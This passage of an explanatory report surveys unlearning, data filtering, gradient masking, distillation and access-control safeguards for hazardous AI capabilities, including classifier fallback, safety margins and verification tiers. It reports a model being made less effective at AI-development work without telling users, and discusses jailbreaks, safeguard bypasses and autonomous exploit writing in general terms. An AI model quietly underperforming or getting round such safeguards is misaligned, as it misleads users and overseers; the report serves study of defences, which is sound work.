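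Other evidence supports them. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that cancelling a single direction in an RMU model's activations brings back much of the hazardous knowledge, though not all of it. So RMU seems to work partly by adding a lot of noise to the model and partly by causing a deeper loss of knowledge. Li and colleagues had themselves written that RMU perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes so few layers. The test scores are suspicious too. A person who knew no biology could get 46% by always choosing the longest option, so a model that falls to 25% has probably lost more than facts.

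One explanation, from Li, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, is that training reaches its target in the easiest way, and suppressing a hazardous answer is often easier than removing whatever produces it. Weights that had little to do with the answer come to suppress it, while the weights that encode it remain. Their method, FDCU, estimates whether each weight helps to produce the hazardous answer and largely blocks changes to those that don't. It also limits changes to weights that matter for general ability. Training then has to change mainly the weights that hold the hazardous knowledge.

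### Filtering the training data

Data filtering avoids this difficulty by keeping the material out of the training data. But the developer has to decide what to leave out before an expensive training run, and can't change the decision without training again.

A training set contains hundreds of millions of documents or more, far too many for people to read or for a large model to check one by one. O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this by putting a cheap test in front of a better one:

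1. A language model read the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set and listed their key terms.
2. A simple program searched every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, nearly 92% of the main training set, went straight through.
3. A small classifier, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 example documents, scored the rest for hazardous content. The pipeline dropped any document that scored above a set threshold.

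They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, most of it in a long main phase and the rest in a short final phase with more specialised material. Their strict filter dropped every document that the word search flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final phase. A looser filter worked the same way in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it dropped 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

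On the version of WMDP without visible options, the filtered models did no better than chance, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted later training on the missing material far better than models with safeguards added afterwards. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions, though, filtering lowered scores less than circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations much as RMU does. Training the models on false biology as well brought no clear benefit and often raised their scores on the hazardous questions.

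Filtering training data does not stop a model from using information it receives after training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a paper's abstract and asked about its contents, the models did well. The researchers argue that an attacker with a search tool could have found the paper without the model. That is reasonable for a single fact, but much less so for an AI agent that can find, read and combine dozens of papers for someone who would not understand them. The researchers also suggest that a company hosting its own model could keep sensitive material in a separate database and connect it only for users it trusts.

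Anthropic's results were more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of identifying text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a definition of harmful content and ask it to judge each document, but this would have been too expensive for a whole training set. They instead filtered the data with a much smaller model that was nearly as accurate, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one of each pair on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

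Filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the tests of harmless knowledge. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, which is correct if one counts only the part of the score above guessing. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, and two-thirds of that margin remained after filtering.

In one failed attempt, they added the more accurate Claude classifier as a second check, and the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model with no filtering. They had measured the classifier's accuracy on documents Claude had written, because no labelled collection existed, and they suspect that real training documents are too different. If they are right, a developer can't rely on a filter's test scores and has to train a model to find out whether the filter works.

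### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Every filter makes mistakes. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), O'Brien and colleagues' classifier for hazardous biology catches 98% of the documents it should, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. A more lenient filter would remove less of the useful text but let more hazardous text through. Shilov and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, want a method that tolerates such mistakes. They let the model learn everything but control where in the network it stores hazardous knowledge, so that they can remove it.

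The idea comes from gradient routing, which Cloud and others proposed in 2024. Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. Before training, they reserve a small share of the weights in every layer for the hazardous subject. They sort the training text into hazardous, harmless and uncertain, and treat each kind differently:

- With hazardous text, the whole network makes its predictions as usual, but training updates only the reserved weights.
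- With harmless text, training switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- With uncertain text, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The original form of gradient routing blocked the training signal earlier, as it travelled back through the network. This disturbed other weights and still let some hazardous knowledge leak into them.

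The method tolerates labelling mistakes because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in biology, the model relies mostly on them to process any biology text, so training changes them most even when nobody has labelled the text as biology. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. With data filtering, the model picked up much of the language from even a little unlabelled Spanish. With masking, the model's Spanish improved much more slowly as the unlabelled share rose, though its English was somewhat worse than with filtering.

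They also trained a model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At any given level of general knowledge, masking removed more biology than filtering, even when the filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability. But the Wikipedia model had only 254 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a commercial model. In the story experiments, the leakage into other weights fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging but far from a test at commercial scale.

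Masking has to begin before training does. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that avoids this requirement for a common type of model called a mixture of experts. These models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The method takes a trained model and reserves some experts for hazardous knowledge. Further training on hazardous text changes only those experts and the router. During training on general text, the router can't send tokens to the reserved experts, so the other experts learn to work without them and gradually lose the hazardous knowledge they already hold. The developer can then remove the reserved experts.

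Researchers can also use masking to test how far the overlap between biology and everything else in a model explains the damage that unlearning does to useful knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes models trained with masking for only some of the steps, which produced different degrees of overlap.

### Unlearning, then distilling

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) try to turn suppression into removal. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies already use it to make smaller models that are cheaper to run.

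Their first experiment is probably the clearest demonstration that a model can retain knowledge its behaviour doesn't show. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second one, the "oracle", on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They did the same with a fresh model whose weights were random. When they then trained all three on Korean, the bilingual model learned much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. It had kept knowledge of Korean that no longer showed in its outputs. This is a serious problem for any method that adjusts only a finished model's outputs, because even a perfect result can leave the knowledge in the weights.

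One remedy is to apply an ordinary unlearning method, which may only suppress the knowledge, and then distil the result into a new model with random weights. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, so it cannot pick up knowledge that never appears in them. Lee and colleagues found that students relearned the unwanted skill far more slowly than their teachers, and sometimes about as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The result depends on how good the teacher is. In an arithmetic experiment meant to keep addition and subtraction but remove multiplication and division, the unlearning method RMU damaged the wanted skills and left some of the unwanted ones, and the student distilled from that model did less well.

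Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the weights after unlearning, $N$ for random noise and $\beta$ for the strength of the noise. The developer chooses $\alpha$, which is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in RMU. At 0 the model is unchanged, and at 1, with $\beta$ also at 1, none of the original weights remain and the student trains from scratch. Values in between use less computing power than 1 but remove less. At its strongest setting in the language and arithmetic tests, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data,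 whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

### What developers report using

Shilov and colleagues cite OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers that have adopted data filtering. But when O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements in 2025, they found that no developer gave precise details of what it had removed, how much it had removed, what method it had used or how it had checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether filtering kept a released model from learning hazardous knowledge or only removed a few documents from its training data. No frontier developer appears to have reported using unlearning, masking or UNDO to remove hazardous knowledge from a released model.

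Anthropic has also become less hopeful about filtering training data. An employee who works on its safeguards has since written that the company considered filtering out material on chemical and biological weapons but decided against it. Removing only the most specific material had a small effect, and the company expected models to depend less on memorised information as they got better at doing their own research. It prefers classifiers that monitor the model's inputs and outputs.

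## The view that the line can be drawn around the model

A developer can also leave a model's dangerous abilities intact and control who can use them. Anthropic and OpenAI do this with some of their strongest models. They argue that defenders and researchers need the same skills as attackers, so developers should restrict access by user and use rather than by kind of knowledge.

### The case for controlling access

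Medical research often involves dangerous material. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Legitimate and harmful work overlap even more in cybersecurity, where a penetration tester breaks into a client's network with permission, using the same methods as a criminal. Anthropic argues that context separates the two: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A company can use that difference if it checks its customers, whereas unlearning takes the skill away from everyone.

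Models also pick up some dangerous skills that nobody deliberately taught them. Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Its Mythos models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Such skills are hard to prevent by filtering training data, because a developer that doesn't know where a skill came from can hardly know which documents to leave out.

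A company can also change an access rule after release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked, because waiting for a more precise safeguard would have delayed the model by weeks or months. By August it had retrained the safeguard to allow ordinary medical and educational questions. A developer that had filtered biology out of the training data would have had to train the model again to make the same change.

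The restrictions place only a small burden on most legitimate users, which counts against the sceptics' prediction that this burden will cause them to erode. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered a block. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the current version of the model scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research with the public safeguards and 75.3% without them. The gap was wider for the previous version on a coding test, where it scored 55.8% with safeguards and 60.9% without. However, these averages don't show how unevenly the burden falls, since a virologist will run into the safeguards constantly while an accountant may never notice them.

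Finally, restricting access can give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos only to cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Finding flaws became much easier, and the partners found many, but somebody still had to verify and repair each one. By October Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

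All of this depends on the company keeping the weights on its own servers or those of its cloud partners. The weights still contain the dangerous knowledge, so anyone who stole them could run the model without the safeguards. For the same reason, access control can do almost nothing for an open-weight model.

### One model in two configurations

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on June 9, 2026. They have the same weights. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards in several dangerous fields, while Mythos 5 was for vetted organisations and had some of those safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains what happens to a request in the company's own apps:

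1. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that run alongside the main model, check the request. They also check everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious.
2. If a classifier detects a restricted subject, it stops Fable from answering. This can happen before the first word or partway through the answer.
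3. The system sends the request to a weaker model, a step called fallback. At launch this was always Claude Opus 4.8. By October it was Opus 5 for biology and chemistry, and still Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking.
4. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back.
5. Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request as well.

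Software developers who connect to Fable directly have to set up the fallback themselves. If they don't, a blocked request stops and the system returns a reason. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, even when Fable has produced no output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It charges only in the fields where the classifiers make the fewest mistakes, such as biology.

Fallback annoys users less than a refusal, which should reduce the pressure to remove the block. But would-be attackers who trigger a block still get whatever help Opus will give, so the line keeps from them only the stronger model's extra ability. The help they get also improves whenever Anthropic upgrades the fallback model. In Anthropic's November tests, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6% at designing proteins that bind to a target, against 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. The weaker models therefore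 need strong safeguards too, and Anthropic now blocks most cyber work on Opus 5.5 as well.

The classifiers at launch covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable's abilities through distillation. Anthropic also restricted some work on building advanced language models, at first by making Fable less effective without telling the user. After what the software developer Simon Willison described as a "huge outcry", Anthropic apologised and made these blocks visible like the others. Willison would have preferred it to drop them altogether. Attackers can learn from a visible block that a trick has failed, but users can't challenge a restriction they don't know about.

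Anthropic also began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on these models, including traffic from business customers. A classifier checks one conversation at a time, but someone planning an attack might spread the work over dozens of conversations that each look harmless. Stored records let Anthropic search for such patterns. It promised to log every time an employee views the records and not to use them to train new models.

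Some companies can't let an outsider store their data, so Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer keeps the records in its own cloud, where automated systems check them, and the customer's own staff do any human review by default. This protects privacy but is a weaker check on a customer who deliberately breaks the rules.

### The safety margin

A classifier can't tell every dangerous request from every harmless one. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories and treats each differently:

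- Prohibited use helps attackers far more than defenders. Examples are writing ransomware and sabotaging a power or water system. Fable's classifiers aim to block all of it, including a few things that defenders also do, such as evading antivirus software.
- High-risk dual use is everyday work for people who test security with permission, such as breaking into a system or writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Fable's classifiers aim to block this too.
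- Low-risk dual use includes scanning public websites and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic would like to allow it but blocks a large fraction.
- Benign use includes secure coding, debugging and reading system logs. Any blocks here are probably mistakes.

The classifier also blocks some harmless requests, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. If it stopped only requests that looked dangerous, a dangerous request in mild wording would get through. Anthropic therefore sets the boundary well inside the harmless side, so that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). This is close to a forester's firebreak, where the owner gives up a strip of useful land so that a fire has to cross it.

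The margin can also limit the harm from the many jailbreaks that unlock one narrow behaviour. If the boundary is far enough back, a user who gets slightly past it reaches only things that Anthropic would have liked to allow anyway. The company worries most about a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour at once. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it blocked still more harmless requests after a reported bypass led to both models' suspension in June.

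The safeguards burden honest users, and Anthropic has been reducing that burden. Its biology classifier learns what to block and allow from written rules, which the company calls a constitution. In the summer Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier on new examples produced from them. Fable now answers questions about symptoms and lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still go to Opus. In September Anthropic also relaxed the cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public model could then look for flaws in software but not write exploits, carry out penetration tests or search for flaws in compiled programs.

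These changes make the product better, but they also show that the boundary is very unlike the nuclear one. Schelling thought that a limit had to be simple enough for each side to recognise without being told. Anthropic's limit is a long list that the company expects to revise, and part of it depends on what competitors' models can do. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, were meant to block the discovery of a flaw only if other widely available models could not easily find it. That is sensible, since blocking what everyone can already do protects nobody. But it means that the line moves in small steps, each of which will probably look reasonable at the time.

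### Lifting one domain's safeguards

"Mythos" is a name for several configurations of one model. Each domain has its own classifiers, so Anthropic can switch them off separately. At launch, Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists the same model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones.

The current versions work the same way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes the two as one underlying model. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, and organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a separate programme for each field.

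Approving accounts separately for each domain is the closest thing to a firebreak that any developer has described in detail. A criminal who took over a biologist's account would still face the public model's cyber safeguards. It also restores some of the clear distinction that individual requests lack, because an account either has approval for biology or does not.

### Versions trained for one field

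OpenAI also trains separate versions for specialists. In August 2026 it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.6 Sol trained further to find unknown flaws and combine several exploits into one attack. On a set of requests from security professionals, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% and GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. The previous cyber version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had complied with 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

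Only approved users can access the cyber version directly. OpenAI's partners, including the security companies Cisco and Cloudflare, can also build its cyber models into products for their own clients. OpenAI has a separate variant for the life sciences, GPT-Rosalind.

Unlike Anthropic's approach, fine-tuning changes the weights. Mythos can do nothing that Fable could not do with its safeguards off, so a complete jailbreak of Fable would amount to having Mythos. A specialised version can have skills that the public model lacks, and jailbreaking the public model doesn't provide them. How much protection this gives depends on how much of the ability comes from the extra training. The compliance figures don't measure that, because they cover only how often each version complies with requests. Training a version to be better at attacks also creates weights that are more dangerous if stolen.

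OpenAI has kept the approach for its next generation of models, which now includes GPT-6.2. Anthropic's November comparison lists a model called GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 61% on a test of simulated cyberattacks where Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. The two companies' models faced different tasks, though, so the scores don't show which model is better.

### Who gets in

Anthropic first chose its Mythos users itself, and in October 2026 it opened a much broader application process. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, each of which covers Mythos and also the Opus and Sonnet models, whose public versions block most cyber work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

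| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Testing critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and bank transfers; research on the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
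| What applicants must show | Identity, a description of their work, basic account security | Evidence of professional testing work, background checks, tighter control of devices and networks | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that the Red Team tier still blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

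An individual applying for Defense Access needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. The requirements for the Red Team tier are much stricter. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference with the sensitive parts removed. A company's own testers must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance.

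Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems and independent searches for flaws under the programme's rules. A firm that wants to use the model for clients must apply again for each service, and so far its clients are not allowed to instruct the model themselves.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. It gives professionals access to Mythos with safeguards designed for research and development, while all other safeguards stay on. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September.

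OpenAI runs its cyber programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, through Daybreak, a project that has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue, which is for most defenders, provides general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for finding flaws, analysing malware and checking repairs. Daybreak Red provides the specially trained cyber models for writing exploits and testing security. For both tiers, OpenAI checks applicants' identity and account security, restricts and monitors what they do, and requires legal attestations.

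OpenAI reports that Blue access raised GPT-5.6 Sol's compliance with security professionals' requests only from 1.5% to 2.0%. The test probably consisted of the riskier requests that OpenAI reserves for Red, since otherwise Blue would be nearly useless for its stated purpose.

In biology, OpenAI asks applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for their organisation, and to describe a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. It has also offered selected institutions a less restricted service, and it considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes this approach as conservative. Asking whether a purpose fits the institution is a useful test against fake companies, which can invent a project far more easily than a research record, but it does little to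 stop a malicious employee of a genuine laboratory.

### Giving out results without the model

Companies can also let people benefit from a restricted model without giving them access to it. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security submit their own code for Mythos to scan. They receive a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested repair, but cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model directly, and that the risk is much lower when they can receive only specific outputs.

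This is probably the most robust of these arrangements, since a user who can't write prompts has little opportunity to jailbreak the model. It still carries some risk, because a list of unrepaired flaws is also useful to an attacker, and the product depends on customers submitting only code that they own. It also suits only tasks that a company can define in advance. A biologist exploring a new idea, for example, needs to ask questions that nobody anticipated.

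### What the terms forbid

A use policy is the part of a contract or licence that states what a customer may not do. It can cover things that no classifier can detect, including what a customer does with an answer after receiving it. Anthropic's general usage policy applies to approved security professionals in full. In addition, every tier of its cyber programme prohibits:

- mass destruction of data or devices;
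- denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it fails;
- damage in the physical world;
- extortion;
- election interference;
- any request with a stated malicious intent.

Offering clients a service based on the programme without permission also breaks the terms, and Anthropic can remove a customer for it.

A developer that hosts its model has several ways to notice a breach. Its classifiers can flag suspicious requests, and employees can read the flagged conversations. The cyber programme requires this human review by default, so most customers can't yet join through Amazon Bedrock, which doesn't support such review. Stored records can show that an account is working through the stages of an attack. If a company gives more employees access than its tier allows, Anthropic's system cuts off all of them until the number comes down.

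A lie about the world outside the conversation is much harder to detect. A tester may say that a bank has agreed to a test, and the model receives the same words whether or not the bank has. Anthropic therefore investigates applicants beforehand and asks for confirmation that someone has authorised each test. Even basic facts about users can be difficult to establish. In June, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it couldn't verify nationality in real time. Some customers in the cyber programme also have an exemption that lets them use Mythos without Anthropic storing their data, which leaves Anthropic with fewer records to search.

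Contract terms matter most for military use, because Anthropic's published list of subjects that trigger a fallback does not include military planning. If a ministry of defence asks Claude to rank targets, any restriction would have to come from elsewhere, such as the model's training to refuse or a clause in the contract.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Where the line runs | Who enforces it | What a crossing would look like |
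|---|---|---|---|
| One model in two configurations (Fable and Mythos) | Between permitted and restricted subjects | Anthropic's classifiers, with later review of stored records | A member of the public gets Mythos-level help with an attack from Fable |
| Specially trained versions (GPT-5.6-Cyber) | Between two sets of weights | OpenAI, by controlling who can reach each version | An unapproved person uses the cyber version or steals its weights |
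| Access tiers (Anthropic's programmes, Daybreak) | Between approved and unapproved users | Company reviewers, sometimes with the US government, and the customer's administrators | An attacker gets approval under a false identity or takes over an approved account |
| Results without the model (Claude Security) | Between finished results and direct use | The product's design | A customer scans someone else's code and exploits the flaws |
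| Use policies | Between permitted and forbidden purposes | The company's monitoring, then suspension or legal action | An approved customer attacks a system without its owner's consent |

Crossing the line in the first two rows requires defeating a technical barrier, but in the last three a convincing lie may be enough.

### Who chooses the defenders

These programmes give a few companies considerable power over an industry that they also sell to. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, they now also compete on access to models, and AI companies help decide which firms get it. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for the first version of Mythos. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from their most dangerous models while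 they consider going public.

The companies reply that they are widening access as fast as they safely can. TechRadar reported that when OpenAI announced its new tiers, it said "democratizing access to frontier intelligence for defenders" was crucial despite the risks. Anthropic has opened its lowest tier to independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software. It also offers open-source projects free scans and has set up a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure them.

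The fund is a good answer to the complaint that too few defenders have the tools, but it doesn't change who decides on access. It pays out in credits for Claude, so it also brings defenders to Anthropic's products. At first, only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so defenders elsewhere had to wait for Anthropic and the US government to agree on wider access. Anthropic has called for strong regulation that would apply the same rules to every leading developer. For now, Anthropic alone decides whether to withdraw access when it sees activity that violates its policies, and a rejected applicant can apply again after seven days.

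## Whether dangerous skills can be separated from useful ones

A firebreak inside a model is practical only if the model's dangerous abilities are somewhat separate from its useful ones. If learning to program also teaches a model to break into computers, a developer can't remove the hacking skill without damaging the programming skill, and can only control who uses it. This spread of ability from one kind of task to another, which researchers call transfer, seems to be strong between programming and hacking and weaker between everyday work and hazardous biology. There is too little evidence to say how strong it is for military planning.

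### From programming to hacking

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it had not explicitly trained the model to hack. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws.

The ability to write exploits improved suddenly between Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser, and Carlini and colleagues tested whether each model could turn them into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. They also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control of what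 the program did next. Opus 4.6 reached at most level 3, and only once, but Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to work on an exploit overnight and found a finished one in the morning.

The model did this with little help. Carlini and colleagues put it in an isolated environment with a program's source code and told it, in effect, to find a security flaw. Many of the flaws it found were previously unknown, so it could not have remembered them. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

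A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That gap was nearly ideal for defenders, but it disappeared within one generation of models. Anthropic doesn't appear to have created the gap on purpose, so its disappearance is weak evidence about whether a deliberate effort could have preserved it.

Outside tests confirm the skill. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports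 that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and also finished a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so these results don't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

They don't show where the skill came from, either, but two other findings offer some evidence. First, the institute estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Results published by METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. The rates could be similar because a common skill drove both, or because companies were investing heavily in both. Second, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached about the same level as Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports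 that it scored 71.4% on the expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models. If the ability depended on one company's particular methods, a rival would probably not have matched it so quickly.

The weak point in Anthropic's account is the word "explicitly". A model trained on much of the public internet has been trained on many descriptions of attacks, and practice at fixing bugs is close to practice at exploiting them. Comparing the model with a second one trained without the security material would show how much that material contributed.

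The evidence for a leap in Mythos Preview's hacking ability is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Companies using Mythos Preview reported many more serious flaws than before, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

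One possible rule is to let everyone use models to find flaws but let only professionals use them to write exploits. Anthropic's public models already roughly follow it. But Epoch AI points out that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms about flaws partly because it was so good at writing exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Exploit writing therefore saves defenders time, and removing that ability would make the model worse at finding flaws.

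### When scores rise together

A broader way to look for transfer is to check whether models that do well on ordinary tests also have more hazardous knowledge. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave each model a single score for general ability and correlated it with the model's scores on many benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety. One of these was WMDP, Li and colleagues' multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

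| Test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 87.5% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (WMDP) | 86.0% |
| Hazardous chemistry (WMDP) | 81.1% |
| GPQA, a graduate-level science exam | 77.7% |

*Safetywashing* gives the first three figures a minus sign because it counts hazardous knowledge as a bad result. Knowledge of hazardous biology followed general ability more closely than performance on an ordinary science exam did.

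The correlation shows what happens by default, since nobody had tried to keep hazardous knowledge out of most of these models. It looks discouraging, but it doesn't rule out separating dangerous skills from useful ones, just as taller people tend to weigh more but can lose weight without getting shorter. The figures also may not reflect transfer between subjects, because a model trained on more text will learn more virology and more history even if neither subject helps with the other. The computing power used in training predicted the hazardous biology score even better than general ability did, at 91.1%.

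Newer work covers ordinary benchmarks only, but it makes the question sharper. Epoch AI fits a model in which each AI system has one number for its capability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula:

$$\text{predicted score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of AI system $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A single $C_m$ predicts scores well, which it would not do if abilities were unrelated. Epoch AI also found that benchmarks from different fields rank models almost as consistently as benchmarks from the same field, with a typical correlation of 0.68 across fields and 0.79 within them. Some of these correlations are based on only a handful of models, and comparing old models with new ones raises any such correlation because the new ones are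 better at nearly everything.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the two explanations for this pattern "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer can only raise or lower performance on all of them together. In the contingent explanation, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and companies pay to develop them all. The benchmark data look much the same either way. The difference matters greatly for a firebreak, because if the contingent explanation is right, a developer could keep a model bad at something dangerous by not working on it.

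Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent view. After it removed the general factor, which accounts for about half of the variation in scores, a smaller pattern remained that mostly distinguished Claude models from others. Claude models were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's priorities at the time. The pattern was only borderline significant, but together with the Mythos results, it suggests that skills transfer more readily between closely related domains. Work on coding didn't make Claude exceptional at mathematics, but it seems to account for much of its skill at hacking.

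### Facts, skills and the case of biology

Researchers have had their clearest success in separating dangerous facts from useful ones. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering and Li and colleagues' early unlearning both lowered scores on hazardous knowledge, while reducing scores on general tests by no more than 1.5 points. With unlearning, most of the loss was in neighbouring subjects, such as virology and computer security, where people who use the model for that work will notice it.

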